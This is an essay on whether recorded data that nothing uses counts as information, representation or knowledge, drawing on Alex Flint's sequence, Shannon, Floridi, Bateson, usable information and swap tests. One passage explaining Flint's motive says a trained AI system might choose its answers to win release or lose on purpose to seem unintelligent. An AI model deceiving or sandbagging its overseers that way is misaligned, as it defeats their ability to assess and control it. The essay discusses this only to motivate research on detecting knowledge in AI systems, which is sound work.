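# Whether stored data that nothing uses is information, representation or knowledge

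## The recording computer and what "no effect" can mean

Computers hold a great deal of data that nobody will ever look at. Such data raises old questions in a new setting: whether it is information, whether it represents anything and whether it amounts to knowledge. Philosophers of information and of mind study these questions. AI researchers have also run into them, because a trained system contains many internal states whose use is hard to make out.

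The simplest case is a computer that saves every image its camera takes. No program opens the files again, the owner never looks at them, and the drive eventually goes into a shredder. Until then, the drive holds an accurate picture of whatever passed the lens, such as a visitor in a red coat at ten past four. If she had worn a green coat, the drive would have held different bits. But nothing else would have happened differently if the files had held other images.

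Those files are a record, meaning a lasting physical state that the recorded thing caused and that varies with it. Footprints and tree rings are records too. The camera files are odd only because they have no later effects.

### Flint's question

The case comes from a sequence of six posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) imagines a person who points to one region of a closed physical system and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks, "What does this mean, at the level of physics?"

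It is difficult to define knowledge purely in terms of how matter is arranged. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, the opening post, gives the example of a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. A harder example is a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Someone testing whether either contains knowledge does not know how that knowledge would be encoded or where any thinking thing begins or ends. The definition cannot take "agent" or "computer" as a basic term. It also has to distinguish between, for instance, an object inscribed with instructions for advanced technology, an ordinary rock, and a video camera that has drifted through space recording since the universe began.

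Flint's reason for asking was that a machine learning system might turn out to have far more influence over the future than anyone expected. Developers search through enormous numbers of possible programs and keep what performs well, often with little idea of how it works. Flint's working hypothesis is that power over an environment requires knowledge of it, so a way to recognise knowledge would give early warning of power. Asking the system what it knows would be unreliable, because a system that understood its own training could choose its answers to get itself released, and might even lose bets on purpose to seem unintelligent. He therefore wanted a definition that would let someone look for knowledge directly in the system's internals, though he conceded to a reader that this may be impossible. He set aside the engineering problem of how to detect knowledge in practice.

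The sequence ends without a definition that satisfied him. Two of the definitions he rejected rest on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They imply that a machine that merely records everything has more knowledge than a person who forgets what she saw but has learned from it. Another defines knowledge by what a system does, which implies that a good map nobody follows contains none. Both approaches therefore have trouble with stored data that nothing uses, because the first counts it as knowledge and the second does not.

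### The go-kart, the ship and the vacuum

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) describes a go-kart whose computer drives straight ahead until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. Flint then adds various sensors and a hard drive that stores everything they pick up. The kart drives exactly as clumsily as before, yet its hard drive holds more about the track than the memory of a cleverer kart in the same post, whose computer estimates the shape of the coming bend from camera images and steers to suit.

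In the second example, an accurate map of a coastline is made aboard a sailing ship, which sinks with the map before anyone has shared it or acted on it. (A human mapmaker would also remember the coast, so it is clearest to consider only the map.) One reader of the opening post saw no problem, since the ship was acquiring information and knowledge may well perish with its holder. Flint replied with a more extreme version, in which the ship is heading into a storm that is certain to destroy it, though nothing on board gives any sign of this, so the map was never going to be used. He would still say that knowledge accumulated on the ship and was destroyed when it sank.

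Another example is a robot vacuum cleaner that either stores video of the people in the house or has built a sophisticated model of human psychology. Flint is less concerned about the video, even if it contains all the raw material for such a model. He would be concerned about the model whether or not the vacuum ever acted on it. What an owner should conclude from finding either one is a separate and harder question.

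The go-kart's log is raw sensor data. The map is a selection, since it includes the headlands but not the waves. The psychology model goes further, because it would apply to people the vacuum has never filmed. A reader may well want to answer differently in the three cases, although the stored material doesn't change what happens outside in any of them.

### Physical effects and content-dependent effects

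Taken literally, "no effect" is false of all these examples. A hard drive draws power, warms the air and adds weight to a go-kart. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports that even while doing no work, an H100 graphics processor drew about 72 watts when left alone and about 122 watts once a program had opened a session on it.

The important question is whether such effects depend on the record's content. In the same experiment, the amount of data in the chip's memory had no statistically detectable effect, even at 64 gigabytes. However, that test varied how much data the memory held, not which bits it stored.

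Ghose, Yağlıkçı and colleagues (2018), in *What Your DRAM Power Models Are Not Telling You*, did vary the bits. They measured the current that 50 modules of ordinary computer memory draw, and found that reading a line of all ones took on average 39.2% more power than reading a line of all zeroes. The power needed to open a row of memory cells, the step before any reading, did not vary notably with the stored values, because each wire that senses a cell has a partner, and whichever bit the cell holds, one of the two rises in voltage while the other falls. This type of memory leaks charge, so the machine has to refresh every row about every 64 milliseconds by opening it, restoring the charge and closing it again. These findings suggest that a record that merely sits in such memory gives off much the same heat whatever its bits, while the heat from reading a record depends on them.

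Computing with data can make the heat a computer gives off depend more on the data's content. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a measurement by Bhalachandra and colleagues, who ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 processor with fixed numbers and with random ones. With the random numbers, the processor drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower. So heat is usually a poor example of an effect that depends on content, but it can depend on content, and somebody with a good enough power meter could learn something about the data from it.

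The way to separate the two sorts of effect is intervention: change one variable from outside, leave the rest alone, and see what else changes. Call the record *R*, let *r* and *r′* be two things it might say, and let *Y* be any other variable, such as the position of the go-kart a minute later. Then *Y* is a content-dependent effect of the record if, for some choice of *r* and *r′*,

P(*Y* | do(*R* = *r*)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*R* = *r′*)).

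Here "do" means that someone sets the record to that value by hand, and P is a probability, because many systems are partly random. In words, rewriting the record changes the probability of something else.

Setting the record by hand matters because a record can correlate with things it does not affect. Suppose a motion sensor beside the camera switches on a porch light. The light comes on on exactly the evenings when the files show a visitor, because the visitor causes both. If someone painted the visitor out of the stored image as soon as the computer saved it, the light would still be on. The heat from writing the file also does not count as an effect of the finished record, even if it varies with the image, because altering the file afterwards cannot change heat that the drive has already given off.

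The alteration must also replace the stored content with different content of the same size. Deleting the files is a different experiment. A recording computer that runs long enough will fill its drive and may crash. Deletion would prevent the crash, but if every image takes up the same space, the crash would have happened on the same day whatever the camera had recorded. Compressed video is different, because a busy street produces larger files than an empty one and fills the drive sooner. The date of the crash then depends on the content, though this is hardly a *use* of the recording by anyone.

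Anyone who claims that a record has "no effect" therefore has to say what it has no effect on. If every electron in the building counts, perhaps every record has some effect. If only what the machine computes and does and what people come to think and do count, many records have none, and the recording computer's records are meant to be among them.

### Unused, unreachable and unreadable records

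The contents of a record can fail to affect anything for quite different reasons, and the reason may bear on whether one calls the contents information or knowledge. The table sorts records by what prevents their contents from having an effect.

| Record | What stands in the way | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unused: it could have content-dependent effects but never does | Only the course of events | The map on the ship that sinks |
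| Unreachable: the system that holds it cannot use it as built, though an outsider could read it | The design of the system | The go-kart's log, if the driving program has no instruction for reading the drive |
| Unreadable: nothing could in practice read it | The form of the record, for every reader | An encrypted camera file whose key no longer exists |

The labels can overlap. The go-kart's log is unreachable for the go-kart, and if no engineer ever plugs the drive into another machine, the log is also unused. Which label fits the recording computer depends on unstated details of its software. If the software includes a viewer that nobody opens, the images are reachable but unused. If it can write but not read, the computer can't reach the images, but its owner still can.

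Stored data can be unreadable to different degrees. A reader who wrote to Flint under the name duck_master suggested a computer that stores only cryptographic hashes of what it observes. A hash is a short string that a computer can calculate from an image, but nobody can feasibly recover the image from it. Someone who already has a candidate image can still hash it and check for a match. Encryption with a one-time pad prevents this check. The pad is a string of random bits as long as the message, and, as Varma pointed out in another comment on the sequence, someone who sees only the message combined with the pad learns nothing about the message without some information about the pad.

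### Effects inside the system and outside it

An outer effect is one that reaches beyond the system that holds the record, such as a turn of the wheel, a message on a screen or a change in someone's beliefs. An inner effect is a change in another part of the same system. Where the system ends is partly a choice, since we can draw its boundary around the vacuum or around the whole household, but once the boundary is fixed, inner and outer effects are easy enough to tell apart.

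The vacuum shows why we need to distinguish effects inside a machine from effects on its behavior. Suppose the vacuum builds its psychology model from its stored video, and the model has no influence on where it cleans. If we replaced the footage with another family's before it built the model, the finished model would be different, but the vacuum would follow the same path. The video therefore has a large effect inside the machine but none on its behavior. If we altered the model instead, nothing else would change inside or outside the machine, so the model is the unused record. Someone who watched only where the vacuum cleaned could not tell the two altered versions apart.

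Inner effects can also be trivial. When a backup program copies an encrypted file, the duplicate depends on every bit of the original, and the copying works just as well after the key is gone. The stored bits have had an effect, but nothing has recovered the scene in front of the camera from them.

### Information, representation and knowledge

In the most basic sense, a record carries information about something if knowing the record's state would reduce uncertainty about that thing. A representation is a state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Knowledge is the hardest of the three to define. Traditionally, it is a true belief that someone has good reason to hold. Flint instead uses the word for whatever is both informative and ready for action, and grants that this may stretch its ordinary meaning.

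The answers may differ because each notion depends on different facts. Whether the files carry information seems to depend on how the world shaped them, not on what happens to them afterwards, at least until someone asks for whom they are informative. Representation brings in the possibility of error. Suppose a scratch on the lens puts a dark figure into every picture of an empty yard. The files still vary with the yard and with the lens, so they still carry information. They could be considered wrong about the yard, or an accurate record of a scratched lens in front of a yard. The first reading would be easy to defend if somebody relied on the files to watch for burglars, but it is less obvious what could make them wrong when nobody relies on them for anything.

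Calling something knowledge also raises the question of who has it. If the police ask the owner of the recording computer who came to the house at ten past four, she can truthfully say she does not know, even though the answer is on a drive beside her. She might also say that the computer knows, and most people would let that pass without deciding whether she meant it literally.

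## What information the recording contains, and for whom

The owner of the recording computer could find out who came to the house by opening a file. The drive seems to hold that information even if she never opens the file. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a way to measure how much information one thing carries about another, and by his measure the drive does hold it.

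### Counting the bits

Shannon's measure begins with uncertainty. If a variable *T* takes the value *t* with probability *p*(*t*), its entropy is

H(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*),

where the sum runs over all the values *T* can take. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a fair die about 2.58. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi borrows the opposite extreme from Edgar Allan Poe. A raven that answers every question with "nevermore" has an entropy of zero, because everyone can predict the answer.

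Mutual information is the entropy that a second variable removes:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).

Here H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty about *T* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *R*.

Suppose that the next turn on the go-kart's track is left or right with equal chance, and that the kart's recorder logs it correctly 90% of the time. Before looking at the log, one is uncertain by a full bit. After looking, there is still a 10% chance that the log is wrong, which leaves an uncertainty of

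H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The entry therefore carries 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits about the turn. A log of a hundred such independent turns carries about 53 bits.

The calculation uses only four probabilities: a left turn logged as left (0.45), a right turn logged as right (0.45), and the two kinds of mistake (0.05 each). The entry therefore carries 0.53 bits whether the kart steers by the log, an engineer studies it, or someone shreds the drive without reading it. A kart that steered by its log would probably end up in different places later, but that would not change how much information the log contains about a turn it has already recorded.

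By this measure, a log can also carry information when most of its entries are wrong. A recorder that gets 90% of the turns wrong carries 0.53 bits, the same as one that gets 90% right, because anyone who knew about the fault could reverse every entry. A recorder that is right half the time carries no information.

However, the four probabilities can't come from a single drive, which has a state but no probability distribution. Flint suggested imagining many runs of the same physical setup with the surroundings arranged differently, and counting how often each state of the record occurs with each state of the world. This gives an objective answer once someone has decided what varies between runs. If the track is always the same and only the weather varies, the turn has no entropy and the log carries no information about it. Likewise, the log carries no information about the turns for a person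 who already has a plan of the track. So the amount of information depends on what one takes to be uncertain before reading the record, but not on whether anyone reads it.

### The imprint on the computer's case

Flint considered defining knowledge as mutual information and then found a counterexample. In the example, a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and stores the object's position in memory. An investigator who set up the container many times with the object in different places could measure how much information the memory gains about the position, without knowing how the memory encodes it. But the light that enters the camera also falls on the computer's case, where each photon might excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time the case acquires an imprint that depends on where the object is. The case could end up with a great deal of information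 about the position, though nobody would say it is looking for anything.

Varma answered that an ordinary observer cannot recover the object's position from the case, because too many other things leave marks on it. He compared this to a one-time pad. Let *A* be a bit that says which half of the container the object is in, let *B* be a bit that stands for everything else that affects the surface, and let the imprint be *C* = *A* ⊕ *B*, where ⊕ (XOR) gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If *B* is as random as a coin toss and independent of *A*, then *C* is equally likely to be 0 or 1 wherever the object is, and I(*A*; *C*) = 0. For someone who knows *B*, the same imprint reveals which half the object is in and so carries a full bit. Varma's own example is photographic film, whose condition before exposure we know well enough to learn something from the marks.

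This works perfectly only if the noise is perfectly even, and it probably isn't. Suppose each site on the case matches the object's position 51% of the time, with independent errors. One site then carries only about 0.0003 bits, but a majority vote over ten thousand sites would be right about 98% of the time, and a computer case has vastly more atoms than that. If the noise is at all like this, the information is still in the case, but spread too thinly for anyone to collect. Another of Flint's readers made the related point that the case's information disappears once the measurements become slightly less precise, whereas the memory's contents can still be recovered from rough measurements.

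A different reader accepted the conclusion that the case "knows" where the object is, and proposed defining knowledge in its most basic sense as mutual information, then building richer kinds of knowledge from there. On this proposal, information is accessible only if it helps the object that holds it pursue some goal. If an event rearranges a few cells in a sleeping person and she never notices, it leaves information in her that is not accessible. Flint liked the simplicity of the proposal but replied that one would then have to say what a goal is. The proposal seems reasonable as a way of using words, but it means that nearly everything knows something about nearly everything around it, so the word "knowledge" no longer helps anyone pick out the objects in the container that deserve attention.

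### Information with nobody to inform

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem", because a telephone line must be able to carry any message the caller chooses and the engineer does not know which it will be. Several philosophers and scientists wanted to put meaning back, but they disagreed about whether meaning requires somebody to receive the information.

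Floridi sets out a definition of information as data that are well formed and meaningful. A datum is a difference, such as a black dot on a white page. He holds that data can have a meaning independently of any "informee", his word for a receiver of information. His example is Egyptian hieroglyphs, which people already regarded as information when nobody alive could read them. The discovery of the Rosetta Stone, which bears an inscription in Greek and Egyptian, later made it possible to decipher them. In Floridi's view, the stone made their meaning accessible without changing it.

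The recording computer's files largely meet this standard, because an image format fixes which bits stand for which colors whether or not anyone opens the file. They differ from an Egyptian inscription, though, because the scribe meant something by it and expected others to read it. Floridi distinguishes his claim from a stronger one, which he attributes to the philosopher Fred Dretske, that data can have meaning even without an intelligent producer. The camera files fall between these cases, since engineers designed the format but nobody composed the picture. The imprint on the computer's case has no format. It is closer to what Floridi calls environmental information, such as tree rings, where one thing correlates with another and an observer can learn about the second from the first. He allows that such information may involve no meaning.

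The anthropologist Gregory Bateson appears to take the opposite view. His lecture *Form, Substance, and Difference* (1970) describes the elementary unit of information as "a difference which makes a difference". Bateson said that a piece of chalk contains an infinite number of differences, such as those between where each molecule is and where it might have been. The senses filter out nearly all of them, and the few that get through become information. Even an absence can make a difference, as when the tax office reacts to a form that someone did not send.

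Whether the recording counts as information by Bateson's test depends on which difference is meant. The color of the visitor's coat made a difference, because it changed what the camera wrote to the drive. The resulting difference between one pattern of bits and another affects nothing, so it seems not to be information. Information about the coat therefore reached the drive but went no further.

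Bateson's wording also leaves some doubt about whether a difference must actually have an effect or only be able to have one. He explained that a difference can have effects because the nerve pathways it travels along have their own energy and are "ready to be triggered". A computer with a viewer installed has such a pathway even if nobody opens the viewer, but a computer that can write and not read has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the weaker reading. It treats making a difference as being meaningful "at least potentially", which turns Bateson's slogan into a version of Floridi's definition. That reading is generous, because most of the lecture is about differences that are actually travelling around a circuit of perception and action, and an unread file is not part of any such circuit.

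Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on the theory of communication, was more explicit about the receiver. He argued at a conference in 1951 that information should be defined as the change in a receiver's mind-set, according to *What is Information?*, a draft book chapter that follows the scholar Katherine Hayles here. On this definition the unread recording contains no information, because there is no receiver whose mind-set it could change. The chapter also credits MacKay with a slogan much like Bateson's, "a distinction that makes a difference", but the Stanford Encyclopedia could not find it in the book usually cited for it. In that book MacKay complained that communication engineers had no concept of information, only a measure of how unexpected a message is. His definition lost out to Shannon's partly because no one could see how to measure a change of mind-set.

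The best argument against MacKay is one Adams makes in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy* (2003), that somebody has to be the first person to learn any given fact. Fingerprints on a gun may carry information about who fired it before a detective lifts them, and radiation may have carried information about the Big Bang through space long before anyone could detect it. If the information did not exist until the detective's mind changed, it would be hard to explain why he learned the killer's name from the gun and not from the doorknob. A follower of MacKay could reply that the prints were only *potential* information until then. But that reply grants that the gun already had something the doorknob lacked, which is usually called "information".

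MacKay's question is still worth asking despite Adams's argument. It is useful to know both whether a record could inform someone and whether it has informed anyone, and Shannon did not expect a single concept of information to serve every purpose. Unqualified mutual information is too permissive a test of whether a record could inform someone. It does not distinguish the camera file from the imprint on the case, although the owner could learn who her visitor was from the file but not from the imprint.

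### Digital abstraction layers and the data recorder

Flint's next definition was meant to separate the memory from the case. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, but a computer's designers sort all of them into two groups, "high" and "low". Someone who knows which group every cell is in can work out which groups the cells will be in next, without knowing where any single electron is. Flint calls a grouping with this property a digital abstraction layer. In symbols, if *g*(*x*) is the group to which the detailed arrangement *x* belongs, then *g*(*x*) now is enough to predict *g*(*x*) a moment later. (For a computer with a camera, one also needs to know what the camera is feeding in.)

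Most ways of grouping a system's detailed states do not allow one to predict what will happen next from the group alone. For example, a large pattern in Conway's Game of Life can imitate a second Game of Life, with each cell of the imitation made of many thousands of ordinary cells. If one groups the detailed patterns by which of the large cells are on, one can use the rules of the game to predict what the large cells will do next, but grouping the patterns by whether each row contains an even or odd number of live cells does not allow one to predict anything. The bases in DNA are also groups, since a great many arrangements of atoms count as the same base. There are four bases, so each position in the sequence stores two bits.

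Flint then proposed that knowledge is mutual information between the groups in some region and the detailed state of the whole system. The object's stored position counts as knowledge under this definition because it consists of highs and lows in memory cells. The photon imprints don't count, because sorting the case's electrons into groups doesn't help anyone predict anything about the case.

He hoped that the proposal would also deal with self-knowledge. Any object has perfect mutual information with itself, since I(*X*; *X*) = H(*X*), so by this measure a rock is a perfect map of itself. A computer that examines its own processor under an electron microscope and draws the circuit does learn something, but its mutual information with itself was already complete. With abstraction layers, the rock scores zero and the computer's score rises as the diagram fills its memory. But the score would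 rise just as much if random bits filled the memory. The high-low pattern is part of the computer's detailed state, so the mutual information between them is always the entropy of the pattern, whatever the pattern is about. Avoiding this requires comparing the memory with something outside it, such as the processor alone.

The recording computer is a more serious problem for the proposal. Its files sit in a digital abstraction layer as good as any other, and they carry at least as much information about the surroundings as anything the computer could work out from them. Flint was willing to say that a data recorder accumulates some knowledge. But he also considered a robot vacuum that turns its recordings into a model of human psychology and discards the footage. By any measure based on mutual information, the vacuum gains no knowledge by doing this and probably loses some, which Flint found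 strange.

### Why a model adds no bits

This verdict follows from a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let *X* be the recordings, *Y* whatever they are about and *M* a model that some program computes from *X* alone. The theorem states that

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*).

The proof takes only a few lines. There are two ways to add up the information that the recordings and the model carry together:

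I(*Y*; *X*, *M*) = I(*Y*; *X*) + I(*Y*; *M* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *M*) + I(*Y*; *X* | *M*).

The program built the model from the recordings alone, so the model tells someone who already has the recordings nothing more about *Y*, and I(*Y*; *M* | *X*) is zero. The last term, I(*Y*; *X* | *M*), cannot be negative, so the model contains at most as much information about *Y* as the recordings do. Because I(*Y*; *M* | *X*) is zero, a vacuum that keeps its footage and also builds the model has exactly as many bits about the household as one that only keeps the footage.

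Suppose that the go-kart logs each turn with three sensors, each of which is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Together, the three readings carry about 0.86 bits about the turn. A simple program could replace them with a single estimate, their majority vote, which is right 97.2% of the time and carries about 0.82 bits. About 0.04 bits are lost because the program discards whether the vote was unanimous or split. Yet a steering program needs the estimate, and if it can handle only one reading at a time, it would do better with the estimate than with any of the raw readings.

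Shannon's theory measures what someone with unlimited skill and time could learn from a record. Such a reader doesn't need a model, because she could build it herself from the footage, so this is not a flaw in the theorem.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, keep the form of Shannon's definition but limit the reader. They describe a reader by a set 𝒱 of rules that the reader is able to apply. Each rule *f* takes a record *x* and gives a probability to every possible value of *Y*. If the true value turns out to be *y*, the rule pays a penalty of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*), which is zero for a rule that was certain and right, one bit for a rule that gave the truth a 50% chance and about 3.3 bits for a rule that gave it 10%. The uncertainty that remains after reading is the lowest average penalty that any rule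 in the set can achieve:

H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in 𝒱 of E[−log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)].

The uncertainty before reading, H_𝒱(*Y* | ∅), is the lowest average penalty for a rule that receives no record. The usable information, or 𝒱-information, is the difference:

I_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H_𝒱(*Y* | ∅) − H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*).

Xu and colleagues impose one technical condition, which they call optional ignorance. If a reader can make a prediction using a record, she must also be able to make it while ignoring the record. This guarantees that the usable information is never negative. It is zero whenever *X* and *Y* are independent, and it equals ordinary mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible rule. Unlike mutual information, it can be much greater in one direction than in the other. For any realistic reader, for example, an image provides a lot of usable information about its hash, but the hash provides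 almost none about the image.

A file with two bits in it shows how much the reader matters. Let *Y* be a one-bit message and *K* a random key bit, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The file holds the key and the encrypted bit *E* = *Y* ⊕ *K*. There are four equally likely cases:

| Key *K* | Encrypted bit *E* | Message *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The message is 1 exactly when the two stored bits differ, so the file determines the message. The mutual information between the file and the message is one bit, although neither stored bit alone helps to determine the message.

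A linear reader can only form a weighted sum *s* = *aK* + *bE* + *c* and convert it into a probability that the message is 1, with a higher sum always giving a higher probability. (The usual conversion is 1/(1 + e^−*s*).) The two possible sums are *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* when the message is 0, and *b* + *c* and *a* + *c* when it is 1. Both pairs have the same average, so no choice of weights can raise the average sum for one message without raising it equally for the other. Because the penalty grows faster the further a prediction goes wrong, this reader does best by setting all the weights to zero and predicting 50% every time. Her average penalty is then one bit, the same as before she saw the file, so the usable information is 0 bits.

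A reader who can compute XOR has a rule that is right in all four cases. Her penalty falls from one bit to zero, so for her the same file contains one bit of usable information.

Suppose next that a program decrypts the message and writes it to the file. The mutual information stays at one bit, as the data processing inequality requires, but the linear reader can now copy the answer, so her usable information rises from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, in violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with the same measure, says instead that nothing has been violated, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The two descriptions are compatible, because the inequality still holds for Shannon's mutual information, and 𝒱-information is a different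 quantity.

This resolves the puzzle about the vacuum's psychology model. The model contains no more information about the family than the footage did, and may contain less, but a reader who could get very little out of thousands of hours of video may be able to get a good deal out of the model. The idea also matters in practice to AI researchers, because the small classifiers they use to try to read a neural network's internal states are limited readers in this sense. The information available to a limited reader is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is notoriously hard to estimate for complicated data such as images. With a restricted set of rules, one can train the best rule on examples and see how well it predicts, and Xu and colleagues prove limits on how far off such an estimate is likely to be.

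Information can be usable without being used. The definition depends on how well the best rule in 𝒱 *would* do, whether or not anyone applies it. The map on the sinking ship therefore contains a lot of usable information for any sailor who can read a chart, until the ship sinks. But if the go-kart's driving program has no instruction for reading the drive, every rule available to it ignores the log, so the log contains 0 bits of usable information for the kart, though it contains plenty for an engineer with a cable.

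These figures are averages, and the value for an individual record can be lower. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls 𝒱-information an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information and describes a version for single cases, which can be negative. In the go-kart example, a correct entry raises the probability of the true turn from 50% to 90%, a gain of about 0.85 bits. A mistaken entry lowers it to 10%, a loss of about 2.3 bits, which leaves the reader worse off than having no entry. The average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is the same 0.53 bits as before.

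### How much effort a reader may spend

How much a reader gains from a computed model depends on what she can compute herself and how quickly. If she can do everything the vacuum's model-building program does and then apply any of her usual rules to the result, the footage is already at least as useful to her as the model, and building the model adds nothing. The model helps only a reader who could not have built it, or could not have built it in time. Given a week, a vacuum might extract the same predictions from its raw video, but if it has to decide within a second what to do about the person in the doorway, the model makes a large difference.

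A reader of Flint's sequence had proposed a similar measure of the knowledge in a region, which was how many yes-or-no questions about a subject an observer new to the subject could confidently answer by studying that region, with a limit on effort. Flint agreed and offered an ordering of sources. One can learn chemistry from a textbook, from the journal papers behind the textbook, from the raw experimental data behind the papers, or from the apparatus and materials that produced the data. Each lets one answer more questions than the one before, but takes more effort. With enough work, a person could in principle learn everything in the textbook from the apparatus, along with much that the textbook leaves out, such as the weight of a particular flask.

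In this ordering, the recording computer's files are like the raw data, and the vacuum's psychology model is closer to the textbook. The imprint on the computer's case comes last, because recovering the object's position from it would take more effort than anyone could make. So a limit on effort separates the computer's memory from its case, as Flint's abstraction layers did, and it also separates the recordings from the model, which those layers could not do.

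But usable information depends on a reader, and Flint had wanted a definition that someone could apply to a sealed container without first deciding what counted as an agent. The reader can be made quite impersonal, for instance by letting 𝒱 contain every program that finishes within a million steps on some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the number of steps and the question. For almost any realistic reader, the psychology model may be more useful than the footage for predicting what a member of the family will do when the doorbell rings, though the footage is much more useful for finding out what color coat the visitor wore. Flint saw this difficulty. He thought that a definition should give more weight to general and useful questions, such as how to make a certain molecule, than to the distance between two flasks, but he did not know how to measure that.

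### What remains in an unreadable record

Finally, suppose the owner encrypts her camera files and loses the key. How much information is left depends on the type of encryption. If she used a one-time pad and destroyed it, the files carry no information about what the images show, and no amount of computing can recover the images.

Ordinary encryption uses a short key, often of 256 bits, for a file of any length. Let *X* be an image, *K* the key and *E* the encrypted file. Anyone who had both *E* and *K* could recover *X*, so all the uncertainty about *X* that remains in the presence of *E* comes from not knowing the key:

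H(*X* | *E*) ≤ H(*K*) = 256 bits.

If the image has an entropy of eight million bits, the encrypted file still carries at least 7,999,744 of them, so losing the key has removed almost no information in Shannon's sense. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every key and keep the one that produced a picture instead of static. For any reader with realistic limits on computing power and time, the usable information about the scene is close to zero. Xu and colleagues begin with a similar case, in which intercepted messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are no help to anyone who can't decrypt them.

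| Record | Mutual information with what it records | Usable by the system that holds it | Usable by a realistic outsider with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the sinking ship | High | High | High |
| Go-kart's log, which the driving program cannot read | High | None | High |
| Camera file under ordinary encryption, key lost | High | Almost none | Almost none |
| Camera file under a one-time pad, pad destroyed | None | None | None |

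The last two rows are about what the pictures show. Neither kind of encryption hides everything, because the size of a compressed video still depends on how busy the scene was. A burglar who could see only the file sizes might learn when the house is usually empty. A reader who has a stored hash of an image and can narrow the image down to ten equally likely candidates gets log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits by checking them against the hash, but the hash is practically useless to a reader with no candidates.

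An unreadable record can also become readable without being altered. If a mathematician found a fast way to break the cipher, the owner's encrypted files would suddenly contain millions of bits of usable information about her visitors, though the data on the drive would be unchanged. Egyptian inscriptions likewise stayed the same when scholars learned to read hieroglyphs with the help of the Rosetta Stone.

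## Defining knowledge by its effect on action

Usable information concerns what a reader could get out of a record, whereas the last definition Flint tried starts from what a system does. It defines knowledge as whatever brings about effective action toward a goal. To make this checkable from outside the system, he looked at how much the system's performance depends on its surroundings being one way rather than another.

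### The swap test

Suppose the kart that plans its turns has observed a right turn approaching and has begun to steer for it. Someone freezes the world, replaces the right turn with a left turn without changing the kart, and lets time run again. The kart takes the left turn badly, because it needs several observations to register the change and by then it has partly committed to going right. An identical kart that had approached the left turn normally would have taken it well. Flint treats this difference in performance as a sign that the first kart had accumulated knowledge about the right turn.

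The general procedure has four steps:

1. Let the system run in surroundings *e* up to some moment.
2. Move it into different surroundings *e′* without altering its internal state, and score how well it does there. Call the score Q(*e* → *e′*).
3. Run an identical system in *e′* from the start, and call its score Q(*e′*).
4. Repeat this for many surroundings similar to *e*, and average the losses.

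The result is

K = average over *e′* of [Q(*e′*) − Q(*e* → *e′*)].

Flint gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. Each is a score from 0 to 100 for how cleanly a kart gets through the next bend when a left turn replaces a right turn.

| Kart | Left turn from the start | Left turn after the swap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans its turns | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Drives until it bumps into a wall | 30 | 30 | 0 |
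| Bumps into walls and records everything | 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the planning kart loses 30 points with a straight stretch in place of the right turn, and 10 with a slightly tighter right turn, its average loss over the three swaps is 30. The bumping kart loses nothing in any of them because it does the same thing whatever lies ahead. Adding a recorder to the bumping kart fills a drive with data about the right turn, but the kart still scores zero because its steering program never reads the drive.

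The swap test, like rewriting a record by hand, breaks the match between the record and the world, but the experimenter changes the world instead of the record. In both cases, a system that relied on the match does worse.

The test also distinguishes a correct picture of the road from a reversed one, which mutual information cannot do. Suppose a wiring fault reverses left and right in the planning kart's picture. The reversed picture carries as many bits about the road as a correct one. But if someone replaces a right turn with a left turn at the last moment, the faulty kart has already prepared for a left turn and scores 90. If it approaches a left turn from the start, it prepares for a right turn and scores 40. Its loss from the swap is therefore 40 − 90 = −50.

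K is less convincing as a measure of *how much* a system knows. A kart that updates its model of the road a hundred times a second will recover from a swap faster than one that updates twice a second, so it will score lower, although its model is better. Flint is right that a swap could still impair the driving of a kart designed for tracks that change shape, as long as the kart acts on a model that takes time to build. But the size of the loss then depends partly on how slowly the kart updates that model. Wear can produce a loss too, though few people would call it knowledge of the track. If a kart's tires have worn unevenly over months on a clockwise track, it may corner worse on an anticlockwise track than a kart that has always driven anticlockwise.

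### Why knowledge makes a system more fragile

A system that has learned about its surroundings does worse than before if the surroundings turn out to be different. Flint calls this the counter-intuitive thing about knowledge. His example is a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the satellite could be in any of ten sectors, and that before the search the computer has a 90% chance of reaching it in whichever sector it is. By the end of the search, the computer has settled on the seventh sector, and its chance of success is 99% if the satellite is there and 1% if it is anywhere else. Averaged over all ten sectors, its chance has fallen from 90% to 10.8%, although it has risen to 99% in the actual world, where the satellite is in the seventh sector.

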